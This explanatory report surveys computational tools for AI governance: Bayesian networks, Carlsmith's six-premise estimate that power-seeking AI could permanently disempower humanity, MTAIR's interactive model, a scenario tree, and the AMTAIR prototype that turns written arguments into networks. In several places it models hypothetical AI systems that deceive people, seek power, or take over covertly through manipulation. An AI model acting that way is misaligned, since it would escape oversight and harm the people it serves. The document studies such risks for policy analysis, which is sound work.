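# Computational tools for comparing worldviews and finding robust strategies in AI governance

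## What the tools are meant to do and the ideas they rest on

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company practices meant to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. The people who work on it disagree about how AI could cause serious harm, how likely such harm is and what would prevent it. Since 2019, several small projects have tried to make this disagreement easier to handle by writing the competing beliefs into models. These are diagrams and computer programs that let an analyst compare two views, change one belief and see how the conclusion changes. Most of the methods were developed earlier, in fields such as engineering risk analysis and climate policy.

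The tools are meant to address a practical problem. The introduction to *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a thesis on one such tool, describes a senior policy adviser who must draft legislation and has twelve expert reports that contradict one another. One author expects an existential catastrophe (the end of humanity, or of its prospects) within a decade. Another thinks such fears are overblown, and a third proposes technical standards with so many caveats that little of the proposal is left. The adviser cannot tell where the authors disagree and where they are only describing the same fear in different words.

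Suppose two of the twelve authors disagree about whether governments should license the training of the largest AI systems. They may disagree about a fact, such as how soon AI systems will have some dangerous ability. They may disagree about what licensing would cause, if one expects it to slow careless developers and the other expects it to drive them abroad. They may agree on all of that but weigh lost economic benefits differently against a small chance of disaster. Or one may use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction while the other means any accident that kills a thousand people, in which case they may not disagree. The type of disagreement matters because new evidence can settle a factual dispute but cannot settle a dispute about values.

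Governments already have large written assessments, which should narrow factual disputes by providing a common evidence base. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) builds on a mandate from world leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and aims to create a shared understanding of what AI systems can do, what risks follow and which techniques reduce them. An adviser still has to work out how a given set of beliefs leads to a given recommendation, and the models are meant to help with that step.

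### Four jobs

Meyer and Snell's *Research Proposal*, an undated request for about $200,000 to build automated tools over twelve months, covers all four jobs that people want such models to do.

The groundwork is mapping risk pathways, which are chains of events and conditions leading from the present to a specified harm. The analyst puts in papers, reports and expert estimates, and gets out a diagram of the chain with probabilities attached, a probability for the harm at its end, and some idea of where a policy could break the chain. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, divide this work into scenario building, which traces causes from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to each pathway. They want the two tightly integrated. Analysts need the estimates to judge which pathways deserve attention,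 and the diagram to see what anyone could do about them.

An analyst can compare worldviews by comparing two or more such models. In this report, a worldview is a person's or group's connected beliefs about how AI will develop, what could go wrong and what would help. The comparison shows where the models have the same structure, where their probabilities differ, and which differences are cruxes. A crux is a disputed belief that would noticeably change one side's conclusion if that side changed its mind about it. Meyer and Snell also want the comparison to separate real disagreements from differences of terminology. This requires a person to decide whether "loss of control" in one model means the same as "disempowerment" in another, because no calculation can settle that.

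To evaluate a policy, an analyst makes a change to a model that represents the policy's effect, such as fixing a variable at some value or lowering a probability, and then checks how much the probability of harm changes. This change to the model is called an intervention. Repeating the process for each worldview shows who has reason to support the policy. Translating a policy into an intervention is the weak step, because an analyst can't tell from the text of a licensing law how much it will change developers' behaviour.

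The most ambitious task is to generate robust strategies. The tools take a set of candidate policies, a range of worldviews or possible futures, and some measure of success. They produce a strategy, often a package of policies adopted together, that performs acceptably across most of that range, and they describe the conditions under which it fails. The strategy may also include signposts, which are observable developments chosen in advance that trigger a prepared change of plan. Meyer and Snell leave the strategy framework to the last two months of their schedule because it draws on all the earlier work, so it also carries over any errors in that work. For example, if the mapping leaves out an important cause, every policy estimate and strategy computed from the map will leave out that cause too.

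### Conditional probability and Bayesian networks

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred. Take two variables: whether a developer releases a powerful AI system before finishing its safety tests, and whether the system causes a major accident. Analyst A thinks early release has a probability of 0.7. If it happens, A puts the chance of an accident at 0.10, and if it does not, at 0.01. The overall probability of an accident is then

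0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.073,

or 7.3 per cent. Analyst B also puts early release at 0.7 but thinks that testing achieves little, with an accident probability of 0.08 without full tests and 0.06 with them. B's total is 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.074.

A and B reach nearly the same total, but a law that guaranteed complete testing would lower the risk from 7.3 to 1 per cent on A's figures and only from 7.4 to 6 per cent on B's. A therefore has a strong reason to back the law and B a weak one, which an adviser who saw only the totals would miss. Analysts can also agree about testing and still reach different totals. Analyst C shares A's view of testing but thinks early release unlikely, giving it a probability of 0.2, so C's total is only 2.8 per cent. This is the main argument for comparing the reasoning behind estimates instead of the estimates themselves.

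The figures support the law only if testing itself reduces the danger. Reckless companies may both skip tests and build more dangerous systems, in which case forcing them to test would leave much of the danger in place.

A Bayesian network extends the calculation to many variables. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows without loops, in which each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the second chapter of Meyer's thesis, gives the rule that holds the network together:

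P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | direct causes of Xₙ)

The probability of a complete state of the world is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. On A's figures, the probability of both an early release and an accident is 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07. We can also use the network to reason backwards. The total probability of an accident is 0.073, so if one has happened, the probability that the developer released early is 0.07 ÷ 0.073, or about 96 per cent.

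The drawback is that these networks need many numbers. A variable with three yes-or-no causes has eight combinations of causes to cover, and one with ten has 1,024. Few experts have an opinion on each of a thousand combinations, so anyone who builds a large network has to simplify or guess.

### Deep uncertainty and robustness

All of this assumes that someone can supply the probabilities, but often the parties cannot agree on them, or on much else. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right model of the system, the probability distributions for its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. In the testing example, the parties might dispute the 0.10, think the diagram omits the most important variable, or disagree about how much delay a safer release is worth.

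AI risk seems to be an extreme case of expert disagreement. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article by researchers who built one of these models, says that one expert may well put a probability at 15 per cent where another puts it at 80, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain. Averaging the two estimates gives 47.5 per cent, which neither expert believes.

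Modellers respond in two ways. Meyer keeps the probabilities but treats them as degrees of belief that depend on stated assumptions, and so asks how likely a catastrophe is if a given worldview is right. Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, prefers to avoid probability estimates and recommends exploratory modelling, which means running a model under many combinations of assumptions to see what follows from each, without treating any run as a forecast. The two approaches can be combined, but they differ on how much to prepare for unlikely events. A planner who refuses to say which futures are more likely may devote a lot of resources to guarding against ones that almost nobody expects. Someone also still has to choose which assumptions to include in the runs.

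A robust strategy is one that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures or worldviews, though it may be the best in none. *Acceptably* needs a measure, and a common one is regret: how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy would have done there. Climate economists have used it for years. As *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) explains, the usual rule is to choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the same rule to climate models whose structure is itself in dispute. With invented scores out of 100, a choice among three AI policies might look like this:

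| Strategy | Score if AI advances fast | Score if AI advances slowly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing now | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| No new rules | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| Licensing that starts once systems pass a set capability test | 65 | 60 | 25 |

The conditional licence is not the best strategy in either future, but its largest regret is by far the smallest of the three. This result depends on which futures the analyst includes, because a strategy is robust only across a particular list of futures. If the analyst adds a future in which the capability test misses dangerous systems, and the three strategies score 85, 5 and 10 there, their largest regrets become 70, 80 and 75, and strict licensing has the smallest.

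### Coordination failure

Coordination failure, the last of the basic terms, is also the most loosely used. It means an outcome worse for all parties than one they could have reached by acting together. For example, two companies may release early because each expects the other to, though both would prefer to finish their tests. Meyer's *Introduction* uses a wider notion, a "coordination crisis" that includes duplicated research, neglected topics and specialists who work in incompatible frameworks. Only some of these fit the stricter definition. Two teams that solve the same problem separately may be wasting money or checking each other's results, as Meyer acknowledges.

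Meyer and Snell calculate how fast the danger grows as safety depends on more domains, such as technical work, oversight of deployment and international agreements. If each of N domains has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 27.1 per cent for three domains and 41.0 per cent for five. The *Research Proposal* wrongly calls this growth exponential. The first domain adds 10 percentage points, the second 9 and the third 8.1, so the increases shrink. A more important problem is that the formula does not represent whether people in those domains act together. It correctly shows that safety is fragile when many things must all go right, but the claim that shared models would help the parties coordinate needs separate evidence.

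### From the 2019 map to the proposals of 2026

This line of work began in August 2019, when Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram mapping disputed hypotheses in AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do reliably what its overseers intend. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Shah was a doctoral student, announced the diagram in *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019).

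The map shows each hypothesis as a question in a box, with arrows to the problems and research programmes that an answer favours. One box asks whether the first artificial general intelligence, a system at least as good as humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work, will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Answering yes leads towards the problem of a superintelligence that resists correction, and then towards research that seeks something close to a proof of safety. A reader who expects advanced AI to arrive as a collection of specialised services has less need for proof and can rely more on fixing faults as they appear. The disagreement about research priorities therefore rests, at least in part, on different predictions about what kind of AI will be built.

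The map has no probabilities. Cottier and Shah cautioned that its arrows stand for flows of evidence or loose relations, not logical implications, and that they had left out premises the field took for granted. Readers can dispute individual parts of the map more precisely than they could a long prose argument. One commenter, for example, asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to humans being outcompeted economically, when the explanation seemed to point to a different box.

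The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project extended the map with further hypotheses and began turning it into software that accepts probabilities. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents the larger model and an initial implementation. The project then produced a working interactive web model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, in which users enter their own probabilities for only one well-known argument about AI catastrophe.

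Meyer's AMTAIR is a prototype that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. In the thesis's *Conclusion*, Meyer calls the validation preliminary and says each component would need substantial refinement before production use. Meyer's case there for comparing many experts' worldviews this way rests on theoretical analysis. The appendix *From Prototype to Platform* includes finding the cruxes that divide whole research communities in its list of what future systems could do.

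The strategy framework in Meyer and Snell's request for funding is only a proposal, and so is the model Drescher outlined in June 2026, which would generate tens of thousands of futures so that policy organisations could test their plans against them. The technique has a track record in other fields, and software for it already exists, but Drescher knew of nobody applying it to AI governance. He urges anyone who takes up the idea to find out first whether think tanks have the time and desire to use it.

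## Drawing the risk pathways

Building a risk pathway by hand takes four steps: fixing the harm and the time frame, choosing the variables, drawing the dependencies between them and assigning probabilities. The first three steps determine what the probabilities mean, though readers tend to look at the probabilities first. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that structural choices are hard to revisit once made.

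"AI catastrophe" is too vague to assign a probability to. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, narrows it to one event: by 2070, people lose control of AI systems that then permanently disempower humanity, destroying most of the potential value of its future. He leaves out disasters in which AI helps the wrong people gain power. He chose 2070 because many of his readers can expect to live that long. An earlier deadline, such as 2040, would have given a lower probability even if he thought the technology equally dangerous.

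Each variable should be a condition that could turn out true or false, and that two people would recognise in the same way. A common mistake is to model only what an AI system can do. Touzet and colleagues distinguish capabilities, which they treat as sources of risk, from risk itself. A system able to write malicious software does no damage until somebody uses it against a target whose defences fail, so the model should include the attacker, the target and the defences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise defines a risk scenario to include the setting and anything that might intervene.

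An arrow from one variable to another means that the value of the first changes the probability of the second. Modelers who leave out an arrow between two variables assume that neither directly affects the other. They add the probabilities last, which can come from tests of AI systems, records of past incidents or expert judgement. For catastrophes that have never happened, the probabilities come mostly from judgement.

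The finished drawing usually takes one of three forms: a chain of conditions, a branching tree, or a network.

### Carlsmith's argument as a chain

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It concerns what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and the picture of the world behind those plans is accurate enough to show what gaining power over people would achieve. His argument has six premises, each with a probability:

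| By 2070 | Estimate, given all the rows above | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
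| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent.

The estimates can be multiplied only because each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 65 per cent chance of a trillion dollars of damage applies only to a world where APS systems are feasible, people have strong reasons to build them, and safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. He argues that developers in such a world are probably building dangerous systems and are tempted to deploy them, which makes the damage much more likely. He puts the chance that all four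 premises hold at 13.5 per cent.

Multiplying unconditional estimates counts the same doubts many times. If each of these events requires the ones before it, the right-hand column shows their unconditional probabilities. The product of those six figures is about 1 in 38,000, but the correct probability that all six events happen is about 1 in 20.

The two estimates of 40 per cent lower the total the most. The first reflects how hard safe systems are to build. Carlsmith expects a fully safe APS system to be very hard to build, but he is less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets, where people can limit its abilities and monitor it. The second is for the damage growing from a trillion dollars, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, to the disempowerment of humanity, a far larger event. Serious failures might also provoke product recalls,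 new laws and international agreements, which could contain the problem before it grew.

Even for this one type of catastrophe, 5 per cent is a lower bound. Without strong incentives, developers might still build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, or they might deploy a dangerous one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also tried low and high probabilities for the premises and got totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Even if he had become certain that APS systems were feasible, the product would have risen only to 7.9 per cent, so he had probably changed his mind about at least one other premise.

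The number of premises in a chain can distort its result. People are reluctant to put any claim close to 100 per cent, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. Someone who gives every premise 90 per cent gets 53 per cent from six premises and 28 per cent from twelve, even if the twelve are just the original six, each split in two. To check for this, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He doubts that the check removes much of the bias, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

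Using fewer premises can also mislead, as Carlsmith replied to a critic in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. When people consider a single question such as "Will AI disempower humanity?", they can overlook how many separate things would have to go wrong.

Other critics object to the chain's starting point. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's premises should focus on how to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than on avoiding one. The reviewer thinks Carlsmith's framing pushes risk estimates down. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has a similar worry. He believes that many things must all go right for humanity to avoid disaster, so a chain should list those things.

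The choice can matter more than any single number. If someone has no strong views and gives every premise 60 per cent, the risk is 5 per cent when six things must all go wrong for disaster to happen, but 95 per cent when six things must all go right for humanity to be safe. Turning Carlsmith's premises into their opposites would not change his estimate, since a 5 per cent chance of disaster is a 95 per cent chance of avoiding it. The two chains give different results because the world is safe by default in the first and not in the second. Before entering any numbers, a modeller therefore has to take a side in a dispute about how well societies respond to danger.

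### The same argument in software

MTAIR's interactive web model is based on Carlsmith's argument. MTAIR built it in Analytica, a visual modelling program. The model has about 150 objects arranged as an influence diagram, which has boxes and arrows like a Bayesian network but can also include decisions. Boxes can contain smaller diagrams, so a user can start from a simple overview and open one part at a time. The front page has a slider for each of the six premises and displays the running products beneath them.

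Most of the additions deal with the possibility that the whole chain is misguided. These are outside-view arguments, which assess a prediction using the record of similar predictions rather than its details. Separate arguments concern how often past warnings of human extinction have been right, how accurate futurists have been, how accurate forecasts about transformative technology have been, and whether this century is likely to be the most important in history. A further argument, which supports the chain, is that humans displaced other species because they were more intelligent, so more intelligent machines might displace humans.

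Users rate how much risk these arguments imply and then set weights. The outside view's weight is fixed at 1, so a weight of 3 on Carlsmith's chain makes the chain count three times as much. If a user accepts his 5 per cent and thinks the outside view implies 1 per cent, the weighted average is (3 × 5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4 = 4 per cent. Research fellows who discussed the model at a workshop preferred equal weights, which would give 3 per cent. The weights let users record general scepticism without attributing it to a particular premise, but don't help them decide how sceptical to be. Some boxes in this part of the diagram only list considerations, and their dashed arrows don't affect the calculation.

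The sliders change the numbers but not the structure of the argument. A few of the experts whom Open Philanthropy asked to review the report were reluctant to accept that structure, so the model can't produce a total that reflects their views.

Some workshop participants had in mind a covert takeover through manipulation and economic pressure, which did not fit well with a stage involving a trillion dollars of damage. Even people who accept the stage have to average over very different situations. For example, if safe APS systems are much harder to build, a careful company may still have built one and be using it for defence, or every system may be dangerous.

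Suppose, with invented figures, that the first situation has a 30 per cent chance and the second 70 per cent. Suppose also that a trillion dollars of damage has a 40 per cent chance in the first and 75 per cent in the second. The overall chance of damage is then 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.645, close to Carlsmith's 65 per cent. The next premise assumes that the damage has happened, which lowers the chance of the first situation, the one with a defender, from 30 to 19 per cent. A chain has no place to record this change, so people have to keep track of it in their heads.

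### Sorting possible worlds into a tree

A tree gives each situation its own branch. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of trees to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault and works forwards, branching at each point where a safety system could work or fail. Carlsmith's chain resembles the single path through an event tree on which everything goes wrong.

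Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, use a tree to sort possible worlds into types. They built it at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams of volunteers carry out research projects. The user picks a danger, such as human extinction or the release of a biological weapon, and a time frame. The tree then branches at four points:

- whether AI makes the danger more likely
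- if so, whether most of the danger comes from a single AI system or from several
- if from one, whether that system has an internal model of the catastrophe, meaning that it represents what it might be bringing about
- if it has such a model, whether it expects the catastrophe to happen

At every branching point the tree adds up the two cases, as in the earlier example of safety testing:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A),

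where E is the danger and A is one of the two types of world. The four points lead to five types of world, so a user supplies four numbers for the splits and five for the danger in each type. Invented figures show how the total builds up:

| Type of world | Chance of being in it | Chance of catastrophe there | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not raise the danger | 40% | 1% | 0.4 points |
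| Danger from several AI systems | 30% | 10% | 3.0 points |
| One system, no internal model | 6% | 5% | 0.3 points |
| One system that does not expect the catastrophe | 16% | 10% | 1.6 points |
| One system that expects it | 8% | 40% | 3.2 points |
| All worlds | 100% | | 8.5% |

A tree adds up the probabilities of different routes to disaster, whereas a chain multiplies the probabilities of its conditions. If its branches include every route, a tree therefore avoids the problem with Carlsmith's total, which covers only one.

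Herrington's team tried to guarantee this by requiring what they call "worldview independence", meaning that people with any view of AI should be able to accept the structure and disagree only about the numbers. Herrington argues that every part of the structure therefore has to be a mathematical statement. Splitting the possibilities into A and not-A meets the requirement, because each world must fall on one side or the other. An optimist and a pessimist can both fill in the tree, and the project's website can then compare their answers.

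While dividing up the worlds, the team also noticed they had assumed that a dangerous AI would want the disaster. They had thought little about powerful AI systems that are otherwise aligned but cause a catastrophe by mistake. After discussing this pathway, they judged it significantly more likely than they had before. Herrington compares the oversight to a chimpanzee reasoning that humans, who can fly to the moon, would never be foolish enough to cause climate change. In the invented figures above, leaving out the worlds where the system does not expect the catastrophe would cut the total from 8.5 to 6.9 per cent. This is a good reason to draw a tree even if nobody trusts its numbers.

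A strict division into A and not-A is only as clear as the definition of A. Herrington admits that "worlds in which AI makes the danger more likely" is hard to define precisely and that the team argued about it. If AI makes war more likely but helps to prevent pandemics, a user has to weigh the two effects before knowing which branch applies.

Less carefully drawn trees often have overlapping branches. Suppose an analyst gives a 5 per cent chance to "terrorists use AI to cause a disaster" and a 4 per cent chance to "AI contributes to a deadly pandemic", and adds them to get 9 per cent. If both estimates include the same 3 per cent chance that terrorists use AI to start a pandemic, the analyst has counted it twice, and the right total is 6 per cent.

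Readers of the post complained instead that the tree left out the questions that most affected their own estimates: how fast AI abilities will grow once they approach human level (often called takeoff speed), how hard alignment is, whether current alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will act, for instance through a treaty banning the most dangerous systems. Several also saw little point in asking what an AI system represents or expects.

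The authors replied that "AI" covers old-fashioned programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue. An automated missile-warning system that starts a war by accident is a very different danger from a system that understands what it is doing. They added that any structure meant for everyone will have parts that some people find meaningless and others find essential. On timing, they noted that the time frame is adjustable.

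The reply explains the branches in the tree but doesn't really answer the complaint about the missing ones. A time frame sets the deadline but not how suddenly AI abilities will grow before it. Alignment difficulty and government action affect the result only through the numbers users enter, so nobody else can see what a user assumed about them. A treaty might reduce the danger in four of the five types of world, but the tree has no single place to enter it, so a user would have to change four estimates by hand and try to keep them consistent. It seems that people with different worldviews can all agree on the tree's structure because it leaves out most of what they disagree about.

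### When one cause affects several steps

A network can represent a factor such as alignment difficulty once and draw arrows from it to everything it affects. This changes the arithmetic as well as the picture. Suppose a pathway has two steps: a developer deploys a dangerous system, and later attempts to correct it fail. If alignment is hard, each step has a probability of 0.8, and if it is easy, 0.2. Hard and easy are equally likely. Each step then has an overall probability of 0.5, and an analyst who treats them as independent gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The correct figure is

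0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34.

The independent calculation is too low because the first step is also evidence about the second. If a developer has deployed a dangerous system, alignment is probably hard, so correction will probably fail too. A chain gives the right answer only if someone enters 0.68 for the second step instead of 0.5, and few people could arrive at 0.68 without working it out. Carlsmith acknowledges this risk in his own method, since people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true and so treat the premises as less connected than they are.

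According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their variables are independent, and this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Checking every pair of variables for a connection soon becomes laborious, because five variables form ten pairs and ten variables form 45. MTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument lets users put a range around each of the six estimates, but it does not represent the chance that the estimates are wrong for the same reason, such as a misjudgment of how hard alignment is.

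Networks take a lot of work to build. Six yes-or-no variables need 63 probabilities if each depends on all the earlier ones, or at most 19 if none depends on more than two. Carlsmith needed only six because he followed the single path on which every premise is true. According to *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, the larger MTAIR map required an extensive literature review and consultation with experts. In the online series *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the team explains that it published a preliminary version of the map partly to collect criticism from other specialists. This labour is one reason later projects have tried to automate the work with language models.

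Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, and AI governance has many of them. For example, an accident leads to new rules, the rules change how companies behave, and that changes the chance of another accident. A modeller can get around this by giving each variable a separate copy for every year, but each copy adds more probabilities to specify.

| Form | What it can show | What it tends to miss | Numbers needed |
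|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One argument, step by step | Other routes to the same harm | 6 for Carlsmith's argument |
| Tree | Several routes that add up to a total | Causes that affect many branches at once | 9 for the 2026 map |
| Network | Shared causes, and policies that act at several points | Feedback, unless the modeller repeats the variables over time | 19 to 63 for six yes-or-no variables |

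Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe disagreed about which form suits which AI risk. Many doubted that extra detail was worth adding when there is so little evidence, because a large network filled with guesses can look more accurate than it is. They leaned towards building several models of the same danger with different structures. If the models give similar results, the choice of structure probably matters little, and if they don't, the difference shows which assumption needs attention.

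A chain is a sensible first draft when the dispute is about one argument, since a critic can attack it premise by premise. A tree is better for finding routes that nobody has considered. A network is worth the extra work when the analyst wants to know what a policy would do, because a licensing law or a treaty usually affects several steps at once.

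## Turning written arguments into models with language models

Few worldviews have a formal model, because building one by hand is slow. MTAIR's working web model covers a single argument, and Meyer estimates that converting it by hand might take an expert days. Two people who later converted another paper by hand needed four to six hours each. At that rate, the adviser with twelve contradictory reports would need 48 to 72 hours of skilled help before comparing anything, and more whenever an author changed their mind.

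Meyer's AMTAIR prototype, built for a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, uses language models such as GPT-4 and Claude to read written arguments. *AMTAIR*, the thesis chapter on its design, divides the extraction into two steps. A language model first produces a diagram of what the author thinks causes what, and a second request then adds probabilities. Meyer separates the steps partly so that a person can correct the diagram before any probabilities depend on it.

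### From prose to a network

The system first converts a paper or web page into plain text and selects the passages that contain arguments. It sends these to a language model with a long prompt to reproduce the author's causal model without correcting or improving it. The language model outputs the causal model in a plain-text notation called ArgDown, in which each line names a variable and the lines indented beneath it name its causes.

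Meyer illustrates this with a short passage. It argues that building artificial general intelligence will probably lead to rapid self-improvement, and that the resulting systems may seek resources and protect themselves. Unless somebody has solved alignment, this behaviour then endangers humanity. Without its descriptions, the extracted fragment looks like this:

```
[Existential_Risk]
  + [Power_Seeking_Behavior]
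    + [Intelligence_Explosion]
      + [AGI_Development]
```

The causes run from the bottom line to the top. Meyer presents the fragment as keeping the passage's structure and meaning, but it leaves out alignment, even though the danger described in the passage depends on it. An analyst who used this diagram to study funding for alignment research would find no variable that the funding could affect.

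Next, an ordinary program reads the ArgDown text and writes out a list of probability questions. The language model answers them, and the system stores the answers beside the variables in an extended notation called BayesDown. In the version extracted from Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, the decision to deploy a possibly misaligned system has two causes, with these probabilities:

| Incentives to build the system | AI deceives people | Probability of deployment |
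|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 0.90 |
| Strong | No | 0.75 |
| Weak | Yes | 0.60 |
| Weak | No | 0.30 |

A third cause, such as whether a licensing law is in force, would split each of the four rows in two, so three yes-or-no causes need eight conditional probabilities. Each combination of causes needs its own probability because causes can interact. For example, a licensing law might matter a great deal when incentives are strong and hardly at all when they are weak.

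The chance that the developer holds the system back follows by subtraction, so eight figures are enough. For a variable with three causes, AMTAIR's method of generating questions would produce 18, covering eight conditional probabilities for each of the two states and an overall probability for each state. The overall probabilities also follow from the other figures in the network, so asking the language model for them separately could produce inconsistent answers.

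The software then checks that the arrows form no loops, fills in missing values and passes everything to a program library that does the network calculations. The prompt includes an instruction to represent any feedback loop the author describes without a loop, which omits part of the author's reasoning. The result is an interactive diagram with boxes colored on a scale from red (improbable) to green (probable). Meyer expects exact calculation to stay practical up to about 30 or 40 moderately connected variables. Beyond that, the software would have to approximate, for instance by sampling random scenarios.

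### Whose probabilities are they?

Carlsmith's argument rests on six probabilities. AMTAIR's version has 23 variables and 29 arrows, and the software generated more than 100 probability questions. According to *AMTAIR*, the language model used Carlsmith's estimates where it could and inferred reasonable values for the rest. The inferred values make up most of the network. None of the four deployment figures in the table is among Carlsmith's six, so they are probably the language model's guesses rather than his views.

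The second prompt makes such guesses more likely. The template, as Meyer prints it, has slots for the questions and the ArgDown diagram but not for the source text. It describes the language model as an expert in probabilistic reasoning and instructs it to make estimates. A model that follows these instructions will give its own estimate of how likely deployment is, perhaps informed by what it retained about Carlsmith from training.

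*Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David, 2026), a survey of how the two fields use each other's methods, distinguishes between two uses of a language model. It can translate a text into a model, in which case a reader can trace each mechanism back to the text, or it can supply knowledge itself, as an expert would. AMTAIR's first step is translation, but its second, with this prompt, is closer to consulting another expert. That may be an easy way to get rough numbers for a single model, but it is a poor way to compare worldviews, because if one language model fills the gaps in ten authors' models, those models will probably look more alike than the authors' views are.

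Some gaps remain even then, and the plan for AMTAIR is to fill them using maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible. For a yes-or-no variable with no other information, that gives 50 per cent. Such a default is hardly conservative for the loss of control over an AI system, although Meyer describes these estimates as conservative.

### A number in the wrong place

The extra questions also make it possible to check the output. Meyer prints the part of the extracted Carlsmith model that leads to catastrophe, with these figures:

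| Quantity | Printed value |
|---|---|
| Humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.208 |
| Existential catastrophe, if humanity is disempowered | 0.95 |
| Existential catastrophe, if it is not | 0 |
| Existential catastrophe, overall | 0.05 |

The first three figures determine the fourth:

0.208 × 0.95 + 0.792 × 0 ≈ 0.198.

The fragment therefore implies a risk of nearly 20 per cent while stating one of 5 per cent. The error is probably in the 0.208. That is the product of the probabilities for Carlsmith's first three premises, the third of which is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones. His figure for disempowerment also includes the next two premises and is about 0.054. Using that number gives 0.054 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which matches the stated total. The language model, or somebody editing its output, seems to have attached a correct number from Carlsmith's report to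 the wrong variable.

The error matters because both numbers look authentic. A reader who remembers Carlsmith's 5 per cent will find it in the fragment and may conclude that the extraction worked. But anyone who uses the fragment to calculate the benefit of preventing disempowerment will start from a risk four times as high.

A similar mistake affects Meyer's practice example, in which rain and a sprinkler can each make the grass wet. Rain has a probability of 0.2. The sprinkler runs 1 per cent of the time when it rains and 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't, so its overall probability should be 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322. Meyer's table lists 0.322 for the wet grass and 0.448 for the sprinkler. The figure for the grass should be 0.453, because the example gives the grass a 1 per cent chance of being wet without rain or the sprinkler. If that chance were zero, the figure would be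 the printed 0.448. Somebody, or some program, appears to have swapped the two results and taken the one for the grass from a slightly different version of the example.

Meyer cites this table as evidence that the probabilities are coherent, because each pair adds up to one. The pairs do add up to one, both here and in the Carlsmith fragment, but that is too weak a test of coherence. A better test recalculates every overall probability from the conditional ones and flags any that differ from the stated values, which takes a few lines of code. Meyer mentions that a future system could detect inconsistencies.

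### What the validation measured

Meyer worried that the prototype might reproduce its designer's intuitions. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, both experienced in formal logic and argument analysis, therefore each independently extracted a model by hand from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how current and near-term AI could add to existential risk. Each took four to six hours. They agreed almost perfectly on the core variables and the links between them, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. *AMTAIR* reports that the system processed the same paper in under two minutes.

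The gap in probabilities is unsurprising, since the paper contains few explicit estimates. The two readers had to turn phrases into numbers, and Meyer thinks that reasonable people could read "may intensify cyber warfare" as anything from 0.4 to 0.7. These differences compound, so readers with the same text and diagram could give a pathway with three such links a probability anywhere from 6.4 per cent (0.4³) to 34.3 per cent (0.7³).

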